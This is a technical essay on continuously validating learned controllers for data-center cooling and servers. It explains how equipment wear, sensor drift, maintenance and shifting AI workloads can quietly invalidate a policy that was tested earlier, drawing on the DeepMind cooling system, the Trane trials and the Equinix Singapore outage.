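# Continuous validation of learned controllers in data centers

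## What learned controllers do in a data center and what validating one means

A data center is a building that houses servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they depend on. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) puts the electricity used to remove that heat at 30 to 40% of a data center's total. Some operators now give partial control of the electrical and cooling equipment to learned controllers, programs whose decisions come from a model fitted to data and not only from rules written by an engineer. Operators test a learned controller before it takes over, but the equipment, computing jobs and weather it was tested on later change. Continuous validation means checking, for as long as the controller runs, that the evidence in its favor still applies, and handing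 control to something simpler when it does not.

### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled server, fans draw room air in at the front, push it over the processors and blow it out at the back. Operators line up the racks so that the fronts face a shared cold aisle and the backs face a hot one, to keep the exhaust from mixing with the intake air. NREL's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a manual from a US government laboratory, puts the temperature rise across a server at about 6 to more than 22 °C. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends air between 18 and 27 °C at the server inlet.

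Server fans speed up as the server gets hotter. If the operator lets the inlet air warm from 25 to 33 °C, the fans may turn 30% faster, according to NREL. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so the fans would then draw more than twice the power (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). A warmer room saves energy in the cooling plant and increases energy use in the servers, usually by much less than it saves. Scoring a controller only on cooling energy misses that increase.

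The warm air goes to a computer room air handler, a large fan that blows it over a coil carrying cold water, called chilled water. The air comes out cooler and the water comes out warmer. In recent efficient plants, the water typically enters at 17 to 20 °C and returns at 20 to 25 °C (Talib, 2025, *The intelligent loop*). Pumps return the water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the chilled water into a second, hotter circuit, the condenser water. A cooling tower evaporates a little of the condenser water into the outside air, and the heat leaves with the vapor. Many plants have no tower. In a survey by Uptime Institute (2025), a firm that inspects and rates data centers, the most common cooling equipment for removing heat was the air-cooled chiller, which blows the heat directly outdoors.

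Denser servers use cold plates, metal blocks with liquid channels that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit, which contains a pump and a heat exchanger, transfers the heat from that liquid to the building's water. Cold plates can tolerate coolant above 30 °C, but most operators run it cooler, as Uptime Institute (2025) notes. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has 25 of these units for 74 cabinets and gives off 8 to 28 MW of heat, depending on the jobs it runs. A glycol mixture carries the heat to a warm-water loop, which transfers it to the cooling towers' water.

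A controller acts on this chain mostly through setpoints, target values that faster, simpler control loops hold. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) models a plant in which the controller could set the temperature of the chilled water, the temperature of the air leaving the air handlers, and the speed of their fans. Elsewhere, controllers also set pump speeds, valve positions, the pressure difference across the water loop, and the number of chillers running. Controllers typically send new setpoints every few minutes. Sending them much more often would gain little, since the air and water take minutes to respond and the sensors report at about the same interval.

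### Rules and learned policies

Without a learned controller, a plant runs on its sequence of operations, a written set of rules programmed into the building management system that fixes what each machine does in each condition. A typical rule (with invented numbers) would start a second chiller once the first had run above 90% capacity for fifteen minutes, and stop it when the load fell below some lower threshold. An engineer can read the rules and predict what the plant will do. This is much of their appeal, and it is why they usually serve as the conservative fallback, a simpler controller that gives up some efficiency for predictable safety and can take over at any time.

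At Frontier, the pumps of the warm-water loop run at fixed speeds whatever the computer is doing, pushing about 200 kg of water a second from November to April and 350 to 400 from May to October. Jadhav and Liu calculate that this is 2.9 times the minimum flow that would keep the equipment thermally safe. Pump power, like fan power, rises roughly with the cube of flow, so this safety margin uses a lot of power.

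Rules also tend to govern machines one at a time, although changing one shifts load onto others. The best policy that Zhang and colleagues trained in simulation set the chilled water colder than the rules did and cut total consumption by 4.09%. The chillers drew more power, but the pumps drew less because colder water carries the same heat at a lower flow, and the policy also slowed the air-handler fans. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08%. Standard advice is to keep the water warm, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* says warmer water and reduced airflow could save 20% at the chiller. Few people would write the colder-water rule by hand, and it saves energy only while the chillers, pumps and fans keep roughly the efficiencies they had when the policy was trained.

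Researchers describe such a policy in the notation of a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the plant is in a state $s_t$, which covers temperatures, flows, server load and weather. The controller takes an action $a_t$, here a set of setpoints. The transition function $M(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$. A reward $R(s, a)$ scores the step, for example as minus the energy used. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward

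$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that carries out this search by trial and error, on the real plant, in a simulation or from old records.

Service limits are the bounds on temperature, latency or power that the operator has promised to keep. They constrain the controller at every step, written as $C(s_t, a_t) \le \epsilon_c$. Zhang and colleagues used limits of 18 to 27 °C for inlet temperature and 30 to 60% for relative humidity. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for every breach, which discourages breaches without ruling them out. They can also replace any unsafe action with the nearest safe one before it reaches the plant, if they know which actions are safe.

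Here $M$ stands for everything outside the controller, including the machines, the jobs and the weather. When a pump wears, $M$ changes but the policy $\pi$ does not. The policy receives sensor readings rather than $s_t$ itself, so if a thermometer drifts by a degree, the policy's input changes even though the plant has not.

### The Google and DeepMind cooling system

The best-known learned controller in a data center began as a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and carried out by hand. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built it in 2016. Jadhav and Liu note that it was reported at the time to cut cooling energy by 40%, and that critics later objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result. Operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but told the developers that following them took too much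 effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the system sends a snapshot from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence actions and those that break the safety constraints, then picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The on-site control system checks that choice against its own limits before carrying it out. In the notation above, the networks estimate $M$ and $R$, and a search over that estimate produces the policy. If the estimate goes out of date, so does the policy, even if the code hasn't changed.

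Gamble and Gao measured performance in kW per ton, the electrical power used per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed). The improvement was 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, while the training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They attribute the growth in savings to the additional data. But their baseline is the plants' own performance before AI control, and a cool winter, a different server load or a repaired machine could also have changed the figure. Winter certainly mattered, since one operator told them he was amazed to see the system use the cold to make colder water than usual. They plot a trailing twelve-month average, which evens out the seasons only once it contains a full year of AI control. A switchback test, which alternates between the AI and the previous controller on the same plant, would have come closer to isolating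 the AI's share of the improvement.

The developers confined the system to a narrow range of operation, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Each time they widened it, the policy would be operating in conditions where it had no track record. They also listed eight safety mechanisms. The right-hand column below is an inference from the developers' short descriptions.

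| Mechanism | What it does | Could it notice slow change? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that AI control keeps to the safety constraints | Only once a limit breaks |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation | No, it waits for a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden jumps during failover | No |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against limits in the cloud and again on site | No, a poor action within limits passes |
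| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud and the plant in contact | No, it reveals only a lost link |
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards low-confidence actions | Sometimes, if the change produces unfamiliar inputs |
| Backup rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends | No |
| Human override | Lets operators take control at any time | Only if a person spots the change first |

Uncertainty estimation is the most promising of these, but it can miss changes in the equipment. A fouled heat exchanger may change the effect of a given action while every sensor reading stays within its familiar range, and the networks would then make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty. None of the eight compares this week's energy use with what the old rules would have used, so the 30% saving could disappear without triggering any of them. The system did keep collecting training data,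 and retraining can adjust for some slow changes, but it can just as easily build a sensor's error into the model.

### Other controllers, and how far operators trust them

Learned controllers also work inside the servers. Some adjust processor clock speeds to trade performance for power. Others lend a customer's idle processor cores to background jobs and must return them before the customer is delayed. In storage, a model can predict that a drive will respond slowly and send the request to another copy of the data. In fleet maintenance, a model can choose whether to reboot a faulty server or send a technician. Many of these decisions are made far faster than decisions about cooling setpoints, and a bad one results in slow or lost work instead of heat. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026), a research review, lists combined control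 of clock speeds and fans as one of the few server-level approaches tested on physical hardware.

It is hard to say how many data centers run such controllers in 2026. Talib names Google and Meta as users in live cooling plants and describes Microsoft's projects as pilots. Other operators can buy commercial products. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics, and reports Vigilent's statement that its software, in use since 2008, has never caused an outage because its fail-safes default to full cooling. Large language models play no part in controlling chilled water, according to Talib. Smolaks describes adoption as slow, and *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that few organizations have experience with AI built for data centers. Those that do tend not to share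 their results, for fear of losing a competitive advantage. The survey does not report what share of plants use learned controllers.

It does give figures on trust, though people often quote older ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a fall from 76% to 58% between 2022 and 2024. The original is in the survey by Uptime Institute (2024), which asked operators whether they would trust an adequately trained AI to make operational decisions in a data center: 76% said yes in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Among the usual objections were opaque decisions, unclear accountability and new points of failure. That series then stops. For the following year Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a list of uses, and the answers spread widely:

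| Share who would allow AI to do this | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Control equipment, such as setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the uses listed | 6% | 9% |

With about 600 respondents each year, a drop from 35 to 31% could be sampling error. The evidence is stronger that about two in three operators would not let software of this kind change a cooling setpoint, even within bounds they had chosen themselves. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers are based on reports about consumer chatbots and expect them to shift with first-hand experience. On average, more than 90% of the same operators were very or mostly confident in the quality of their operational data, which comes from the same sensors that a learned controller uses.

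### Validation as a claim about one plant at one time

A validation claim is complete only when it specifies a policy, a plant, a workload and a period. It states that policy $\pi$ controlled plant $P$ under workload $W$ during period $T$, kept every constraint, and used $x$ percent less energy than baseline $\pi_0$. The operating envelope consists of the loads, weather, equipment states and actions that the test covered. The claim is not evidence of how the policy will perform outside the envelope, however well it performed inside it.

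The policy achieved its 4.09% saving on a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant kept up to date with that plant's sensor data. Zhang and colleagues checked the twin against historical records, and its figure for total cooling-plant power was off by 1.86% on average. Some of that error cancels when the policy and the rules run on the same twin, but some may not. The policy saved energy with lower airflow and colder water than is usual for the plant, and Zhang and colleagues point out that records gathered under rule-based control cover few of the possible states and actions. The saving measured on the twin is therefore a forecast for the building.

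Jadhav and Liu validated a model, not a control policy. Their digital twin of Frontier reproduces 47,186 ten-minute records from 2023 with an error below 2.7%, and they calculate from it that better control could save 27.8% of the energy, even with limits on how quickly pumps and temperatures may change. A full year has 52,560 ten-minute intervals, and the records they removed include maintenance shutdowns and sensor anomalies. Removing them makes sense when fitting a model, but a live controller would most need testing in those hours.

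Later accounts of a study can omit that its results came from simulation. Talib lists a reinforcement-learning model at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre among systems "already in live use" and says it saves 11 to 15% of costs. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study that used recorded data from the same center, ran in simulation, and found savings of up to 15%. This is probably the same work. If so, Talib presents a simulated result as savings at a working data center.

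Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Ullah and colleagues classified 28 studies of data center control methods and found 18 tested only in simulation or on recorded traces, two on a testbed or in the field, and three in a production facility. They used a single coder, who worked from abstracts, and put the simulation-only share between 46 and 82%. They propose that every study report its baseline, the boundary of its energy measurement, where the test took place, and any safety violations. To be useful for continuous validation, a record would also need the dates of the test and the condition of the equipment at the time.

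Validation is easy to confuse with verification, commissioning and routine monitoring. Engineers verify a controller by checking that it meets its specification, for instance that the local system rejects a water temperature outside its limits. A controller can pass that check and still waste energy. During commissioning, engineers test that the installed machines and controls perform as designed when a building or new piece of equipment goes into service, but they don't continue testing afterward. Routine monitoring is continuous, but it compares current readings with fixed alarm limits. A plant can stay within those limits for months, with every rack below 27 °C, under a policy that uses more energy than the rules it replaced.

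## How hardware, workloads and maintenance change the system under control

After a validation test, minerals settle in the heat exchangers, technicians recalibrate thermometers, customers bring in new servers, and programmers revise the control software. How much of the evidence from the test still applies depends on which part of the decision problem has changed.

The transition function $M$ lumps together everything outside the controller, so it helps to take it apart. Let $x_t$ stand for the temperatures and flows inside the plant, and $w_t$ for the computing load and the weather. Then

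$$u_t = g(a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t, u_t), \qquad o_t = h(x_t, w_t).$$

The controller sends an action $a_t$, which the local control software turns into the machines' physical actions, $u_t$. The function $f$ describes how the plant responds. The sensors report $o_t$, which is all the policy receives. A hardware, workload or maintenance change can alter any of these, or the reward $R$ and service limits $C$ that the operator uses to judge the result. The table classifies changes by the part they alter and by their timing.

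| Part that changes | Gradual | Sudden | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant response, $f$ | Scale in heat exchangers, worn pumps | Cleaning, a replaced part, moved cables | Seasonal switch to cooling without the chillers |
| Sensor readings, $h$ | A thermometer loses its calibration | Recalibration, a stuck sensor | A roof sensor reads high in direct sun |
| Load and weather, $w_t$ | Growing use of the servers | A large computing job starts | Days, weeks, seasons |
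| Interpretation of commands, $g$ | A valve begins to stick | New control code or firmware | A night mode that overrides setpoints |
| Limits and objectives, $C$ and $R$ | Rising electricity prices | A new customer contract | Prices that vary by hour |

*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups changes more coarsely, into those that alter the transition function and those that alter the reward. New servers do the first. For example, going from 10 to 15 servers per rack raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kW. New service terms do the second. The paper considers only changes that leave the lists of sensors and setpoints the same. These are the easiest for an operator to miss, because a policy whose inputs and outputs still fit will keep running. If a plant gains a chiller, someone has to rebuild the policy, because it has no output for the new machine.

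### New inputs and new outcomes

Machine-learning researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input still leads to the same outcome, from concept drift, in which the same input leads to a different outcome. For a cooling policy, the inputs are the sensor readings and the chosen setpoints, and the outcomes are the energy used and the resulting temperatures. A heat wave causes covariate shift, while a fouled chiller, a drifting thermometer or a rewritten control program causes concept drift. A new temperature limit causes neither, because it changes the standard for judging the plant but not how the plant behaves.

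After covariate shift, the old evidence still holds for the conditions in which engineers gathered it, but the controller may now be operating in other conditions. Concept drift can make that evidence wrong even at ordinary loads in the middle of the operating envelope.

*Research on Performance Prediction of Chillers Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) says that models fitted to old chiller data predict badly either because the machine has accumulated running hours or because the operator has changed the control strategy. For example, a chiller may hold its outlet water near 7 °C for long periods, and a model fitted to those records has little basis for predicting its power use at 10 °C. The experiment tests only changed operating conditions, using measurements from a single 316 kW chiller, divided so that the training and test data differ in water temperature or load. A method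 that aligns the two sets of inputs cut the average error by 74.3% compared with a plain neural network, without using any measured outcomes from the new conditions. Aligning the inputs can work when the machine is the same in both sets, but it would not correct for wear that makes the machine draw more power under the same conditions.

The kind of change an operator faces also depends on what the sensors cover. If the policy receives the temperature of every rack, adding servers in one corner changes its input values. If it receives only the total heat load, the same reading now corresponds to a higher temperature at the hottest rack, so the change in load alters the relation between inputs and outcomes.

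### Fouling, wear and cleaning

A heat exchanger transfers heat at the rate $\dot{Q} = UA\,\Delta T$, where $A$ is its surface area, $\Delta T$ is the mean temperature difference between the two fluids, and $U$ is the heat transfer coefficient. Deposits add thermal resistance, which lowers $U$. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that plants can rarely measure $U$ directly, and that their control loops compensate for the loss, so routine temperature and flow measurements show little sign of it.

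A small model shows what the compensation costs. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats a liquid-cooled rack as one lump of metal and water at temperature $T$:

$$C_r \frac{dT}{dt} = \dot{Q} - \frac{T - T_{\text{amb}}}{R_r} - \gamma\,\dot{m}\,(T - T_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $C_r$ is the heat capacity, the middle term is the small passive loss to the room, $\dot{m}$ is the coolant flow, $T_{\text{in}}$ is the coolant supply temperature (27 °C), and $\gamma$ is the heat removed per unit of flow and per degree. With the model's value of $\gamma$ (4,200 W per kg/s per °C), eight 700 W processors and an assumed flow of 0.1 kg/s, the rack settles at about 40 °C. If fouling cut $\gamma$ by 10%, the rack would settle about 1.5 °C higher. To bring the temperature back down, the pump would need to move 11% more coolant, which by the cube law would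 raise its power by about 37%.

The rate at which real plants lose performance is less certain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. It reports that mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion reduce chillers' capacity and efficiency over months to years, but gives no rate. The compressor maker Danfoss, in *Oil free compressors maintain consistent performance over time*, cites losses of 10% after five years and 20% after ten in oil-lubricated chillers at Tsinghua University. Danfoss chose these figures and sells the oil-free alternative. A paper in the *Proceedings of International Conference on Heat Exchanger Fouling and Cleaning* (2015) reports that electricity use fell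 by at least 24.5% after Australian chillers were fitted with a device that sends sponge balls through the condenser tubes every half hour, though milder weather or a lighter load could explain part of the drop.

*Data-Driven Cooling Tower Optimization* (Lefebvre, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) followed three cooling towers at a large building in Montreal over two seasons, with a sand filter cleaning part of the water some of the time. To control for weather, the study compared six-hour stretches with nearly the same wet-bulb temperature (the lowest that evaporation can reach). With the filter on, the plant removed on average 18% more heat per unit of electricity, and 41% more during periods of high demand. But the filter ran throughout the 2022 season, when the plant used one heat exchanger, and was off for much of the 2023 season, when it used two. Some of the 18% may come from the second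 exchanger or another difference between the years.

None of these plants is a data center, and the figures measure different things. Together they make it plausible that fouling and wear reduce a plant's efficiency by 10 or 20% between overhauls. A learned controller's advantage can be smaller than that: Zhang and colleagues' best policy saved 4.09% in simulation.

Pumps and fans also wear, so a model of them can stop matching the equipment. *BALLAST* (2026) tests a defense against cyberattacks on industrial plants that uses a digital twin to predict whether a command is safe. To imitate the effect of wear, the experiment changed the pump's parameters in the twin but not in the simulated plant. Beyond a mismatch of about 15%, the model needed retraining. The paper estimates that this would take two to four days of fine-tuning on recent logs, but the time was not measured. The 15% threshold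 comes from one simulated system, so it is only a rough guide to others. In a test of heat-exchanger fouling in *Staying Alive* (2025), the squared error of a neural network that was not updated rose to about four times its validation level. Fine-tuning on newer data reduced the error.

Airflow can change without any machine wearing out. *SCaLE* (2026) describes cooling in a server hall by a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the effect of cooling unit $i$ on rack $j$, and notes that clogged filters and displaced cables alter the matrix. Operators effectively don't know this matrix, even for halls they own. The controller can also cause wear, because rapid changes in fan speed degrade the electronic drives that power the fans. A policy that saves energy through constant small adjustments may therefore shorten the life of these drives.

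Server-level controllers also have to deal with ageing components. As a solid-state drive fills up and its memory cells wear, it spends more time on internal cleanup and error correction, so a model that predicts slow responses from past behavior will start to miss some. Transistors switch more slowly with age, which reduces a processor's timing margin at a given clock speed and voltage. These changes vary between units, so a policy fitted to the fleet average can become wrong first on the oldest machines.

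When workers clean a heat exchanger, the chiller's efficiency jumps at once, according to Luo and colleagues. Evidence gathered before the cleaning then no longer describes the plant. This can affect the choice of how many chillers to run. In data from their trials, at one range of outdoor conditions, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons and less than one at 800 tons. The crossover lies somewhere between those loads and depends on how well each chiller performs. A policy that learned the crossover on dirty chillers may keep starting the second one at loads that a single clean chiller could now carry using less energy. Total energy use might still fall if cleaning saves more than the outdated choice wastes.

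### Sensors and commands

A temperature sensor that reads 1 °C too low can turn a safe policy into an unsafe one. A controller that holds the inlet air at an indicated 26.5 °C is then supplying it at 27.5 °C, above the recommended maximum. A sensor that reads too high makes the controller waste energy on extra cooling.

Luo and colleagues found a simple way to check a chiller's temperature sensors. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should have the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe, apart from a small difference due to where the sensors sit. They plotted the two readings against each other and found that they did not always match. At some point a technician calibrated the chiller sensors, and the readings jumped. The policy had also learned to correct for some miscalibration. That correction helps while the sensor is wrong, but it introduces an error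 once a technician fixes the sensor, until the policy adapts. Their system retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so its training data mixed readings from before and after the calibration.

The team also found cruder faults: sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Some readings are biased by design. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 graphics processors (GPUs), where the meters in the racks' power supplies consistently read high. Meta's engineers now take the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches more accurate meters upstream. This improves the data, but it suddenly changes $h$ for any controller that had learned from the maximum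 readings.

The effect of a command can also change. During the Trane trials, engineers several times changed the program that reads the controller's actions and passes commands to the equipment. A firmware update to a fan can have the same effect. If an update reduced the speed produced by a 60% command from 6,000 to 5,500 revolutions a minute (the numbers are invented), every prediction about that command would be off, even though the policy, the fan hardware and the load had not changed.

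The rules that serve as the baseline change as well. Before the trials, engineers recommissioned both sites to prepare them for AI control, and also tuned the existing sequence of operations. Luo and colleagues note that their controller would probably have saved more against an average plant. If an operator improves the rules after the learned policy has passed its test, the policy's advantage shrinks even if it performs as well as before.

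The learned controller's constraints also changed during the project. The team compared its choices with those of the rule-based controller and found several times that the rule-based controller had taken actions the learned one was forbidden to take. The team and Trane then relaxed the constraints, which let the learned controller take actions it had never tried.

How an operator counts energy can also change the controller's objective. *Cooling Matters* (2025), which compares air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, observes that liquid cooling moves work from the fans inside the servers to the central chilled-water plant. Operators count server fans as computing load and the plant as overhead. A controller rewarded for low overhead would therefore score worse after a conversion to liquid cooling, even if the building used less total electricity.

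### From web traffic to synchronized GPU jobs

In 2022, Luo and colleagues wrote that cooling demand changed often in commercial buildings but tended to be relatively stable in Google's data centers. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) explains why power use is steadier in cloud data centers than in large AI training jobs. A cloud data center runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, whose combined power use changes over minutes or hours. In a large AI training job, thousands of GPUs compute in step, stop to exchange results, and start computing again. The paper estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, with each drop taking milliseconds.

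*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the power swing for 100,000 H100 GPUs at 66.7 MW, repeating from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. The estimate assumes that every GPU goes from idle to full power at the same instant. Ardestani and colleagues found that real GPUs reach their peaks milliseconds apart, which smooths the total slightly.

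The fastest of these swings have little effect on cooling equipment. In the rack model above, temperature follows a change in heat with a time constant of $C_r/(\gamma\dot{m})$, about 29 seconds at the assumed flow, so a swing that repeats every second nearly averages out, but the change in heat when a job starts or ends does not. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a changing population of jobs that occupy blocks of machines for hours to days and then leave. For a cooling controller that acts every five minutes, the move from web traffic to training replaces a smooth daily curve with large steps at irregular times. A controller that manages processor clocks or power limits has to deal with the second-by-second swings directly.

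Heat also becomes more concentrated. In the planning figures that Ardestani and colleagues give for the same 150 MW site, a rack of 16 H100s has a power budget of 17.7 kW and a rack of 36 GB200s has 49.6 kW. The site's total power stays the same while the heat per rack nearly triples, so a policy that observed mainly the building's total load could receive much the same inputs as before, even though conditions in the hall were very different.

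Software settings can change the heat load even when no servers are added. Meta first planned for a limit of 960 W per GPU, then raised it to 1,020 W after measuring actual consumption. If all 83,000 GPUs ran at the limit, the increase would add about 5 MW of heat. Meta also developed a program that runs dummy calculations during pauses in training, drawing up to about 800 W per GPU, to protect the electrical grid from swings in power demand. The program removes these swings but adds heat during the pauses. Engineers turn it on by setting one environment variable in the job's software, and the people responsible for the chillers might not be told.

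Liquid cooling changes how quickly a fault can raise temperatures. The modeled rack absorbs 12,000 joules for each 1 °C it warms, and its eight 700 W processors give off 5,600 joules a second. If the coolant stopped, the rack would warm by nearly 0.5 °C a second and be 20 °C hotter in about 43 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes would make its next decision well after that, so fast local protection has to cover the interval.

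Simulations of liquid cooling may also misrepresent how the system behaves near full capacity, where problems start. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which extends a widely used building simulator, models the rack coolant as a fixed number of degrees warmer than the building's water at every load. In a real coolant distribution unit, that gap grows as the unit nears its capacity. A policy trained in such a simulation could learn to supply water at a temperature that saves energy at moderate load but is too warm at full load. New, denser servers push the plant toward full load.

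### The Equinix upgrade in Singapore

Maintenance can change a plant faster than wear or growth does. On October 14, 2023, the cooling failed at a Singapore data center run by Equinix, which rents space to other firms. The temperature rose above the normal operating range, and computer systems at two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down.

An Equinix spokesperson said the failure followed a planned system upgrade, which raised the temperature in some of the halls, according to Business Today's *DBS Citibank outage due to cooling system technical issue at data centre* (2023). In a more specific statement quoted by TechSpot, the company said that a contractor sent an incorrect signal during the upgrade to close the valves from the chilled-water buffer tanks. These tanks store cold water that can maintain cooling during a short interruption.

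*Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (Mondo Visione, 2023) reports that, as a result, about 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' digital services failed between 2:54 that afternoon and 4:47 the next morning, and some 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions could not go through. Both banks tried to switch to backup data centers, but a network misconfiguration delayed DBS and connectivity problems delayed Citibank. Both had rehearsed such a recovery every year without exposing these faults.

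This recommissioning failure happened under human control, and the public accounts do not attribute any part of it to a learned controller. But maintenance can change the plant under any controller in the same way. One wrong command cut the plant off from its stored cold water, which changed $f$ within moments. Tests of a policy with the tanks connected would have given no evidence about how it would perform without them. During an upgrade, the plant may spend hours in configurations that neither the old validation nor the new one covers, even if the planned end state is safe and engineers have tested it.

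### Hot summers and repaired plants

A hot summer can lower a policy's savings with nothing wrong anywhere. Luo and colleagues found smaller savings in hot weather and at high load, probably because machines near full capacity leave a controller less to choose between. Suppose an operator sorts the hours into bins $b$ by weather and load. The overall saving is

$$S = \sum_b p_b\, s_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of the baseline energy use that falls in bin $b$ and $s_b$ is the saving within it. With invented numbers, a policy that saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones saves 10% overall when the two have equal shares, and 7% when hot hours make up four fifths. If only the shares have moved, the summer is covariate shift, and the policy is performing as validated. If the saving within the hot bin has dropped, something else has changed.

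The effects of weather and fouling are hard to separate in practice, because fouling matters more in the heat. In Montreal, the benefit of filtration was more than twice as large at high demand as on average. Fouling that has been building up in a heat exchanger since the spring may have little effect until July, when it can be mistaken for a problem with the weather. Each bin of operating conditions also has to contain data. In the summer of 2025, the cooling power on one switchboard at Meta's site briefly exceeded the planners' estimates, which had allowed for summer demand but not for that much. A hot week is therefore inside the operating envelope only if the test covered that combination of temperature, load and equipment condition. For example, testing a policy in a hot July with half the servers installed doesn't show how it will perform in a hot July with all of them.

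A repair matters for validation if it could change which action is best or use up the margin that kept the policy within its limits. Cleaning a lightly fouled coil may do neither. Replacing a fixed-speed pump with a variable-speed one almost certainly changes the best action, and installing a new control program on an existing pump might too. The number of parts replaced is a poor guide, because replacing a worn pump with one of the same model may bring the plant closer to the one that engineers tested. No general percentage of change makes a plant a new one, since a 2% change in chiller efficiency can matter near the load at which running two chillers becomes better than running one, and be irrelevant at other loads.

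The plant's condition during validation also matters. If engineers validated the policy on clean heat exchangers, a later cleaning restores the test conditions. If the exchangers were dirty, cleaning puts the plant in a condition that nobody has tested. If the policy was validated on clean exchangers but has retrained every night as deposits built up, cleaning restores the tested equipment, but the policy controlling it has since adapted to the deposits.

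## Why a validated policy can become wrong without setting off an alarm

A validation does not come with an end date. The argument that it should expire once the plant has changed rests on four premises:

1. The evidence for the policy came from one plant, under one workload, during one period.
2. The plant or the workload has changed since then.
3. The policy's safety, or its advantage over the rules, depends on what changed.
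4. Ordinary alarms go off when a reading crosses a limit, so they stay silent while the policy loses its margin or its advantage.

If all four are true, the old test is no longer good evidence for the policy, and no alarm will prompt anyone to run a new one. The policy may still be good, however. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues make the same distinction for autonomous vehicles in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their example is an underwater craft that inspects pipelines. Engineers can prove that the craft will avoid obstacles if it responds to commands as their model predicts. In a strong current it may respond differently. The proof then no longer applies, although the craft may still get through safely.

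### When the argument fails

If an operator tests a policy across many plants, or many conditions of one plant, the test remains valid when the plant changes within that range. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (O'Neill, 2021) describes a controller for building heating and cooling that allows for faulty sensors. It generates several temperature estimates, selects one according to their likely accuracy, and uses it to decide what to do. In experiments with a variety of sensor faults, the method significantly reduced temperature violations while keeping energy use efficient. These tests cover a drifting thermometer but give no evidence about a fouled condenser.

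Something has nearly always changed since a policy was validated. Server load differs from hour to hour and deposits build up every week, so if any change were enough to invalidate a policy, no validation would last a day. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the particular change affects how good the policy is.

Sensor drift can cause a controller to make wrong decisions without noticeably changing the building's overall results. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones of a building for 30 days, with a controller that raised ventilation when a carbon dioxide sensor read 1,000 parts per million or more. He compared it with an ideal controller that received the true concentration. The two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions with ordinary sensor drift and on 7.00% with eight times as much drift. In both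 cases, the time spent above 1,000 parts per million, the energy use and the comfort score were almost the same for the two controllers.

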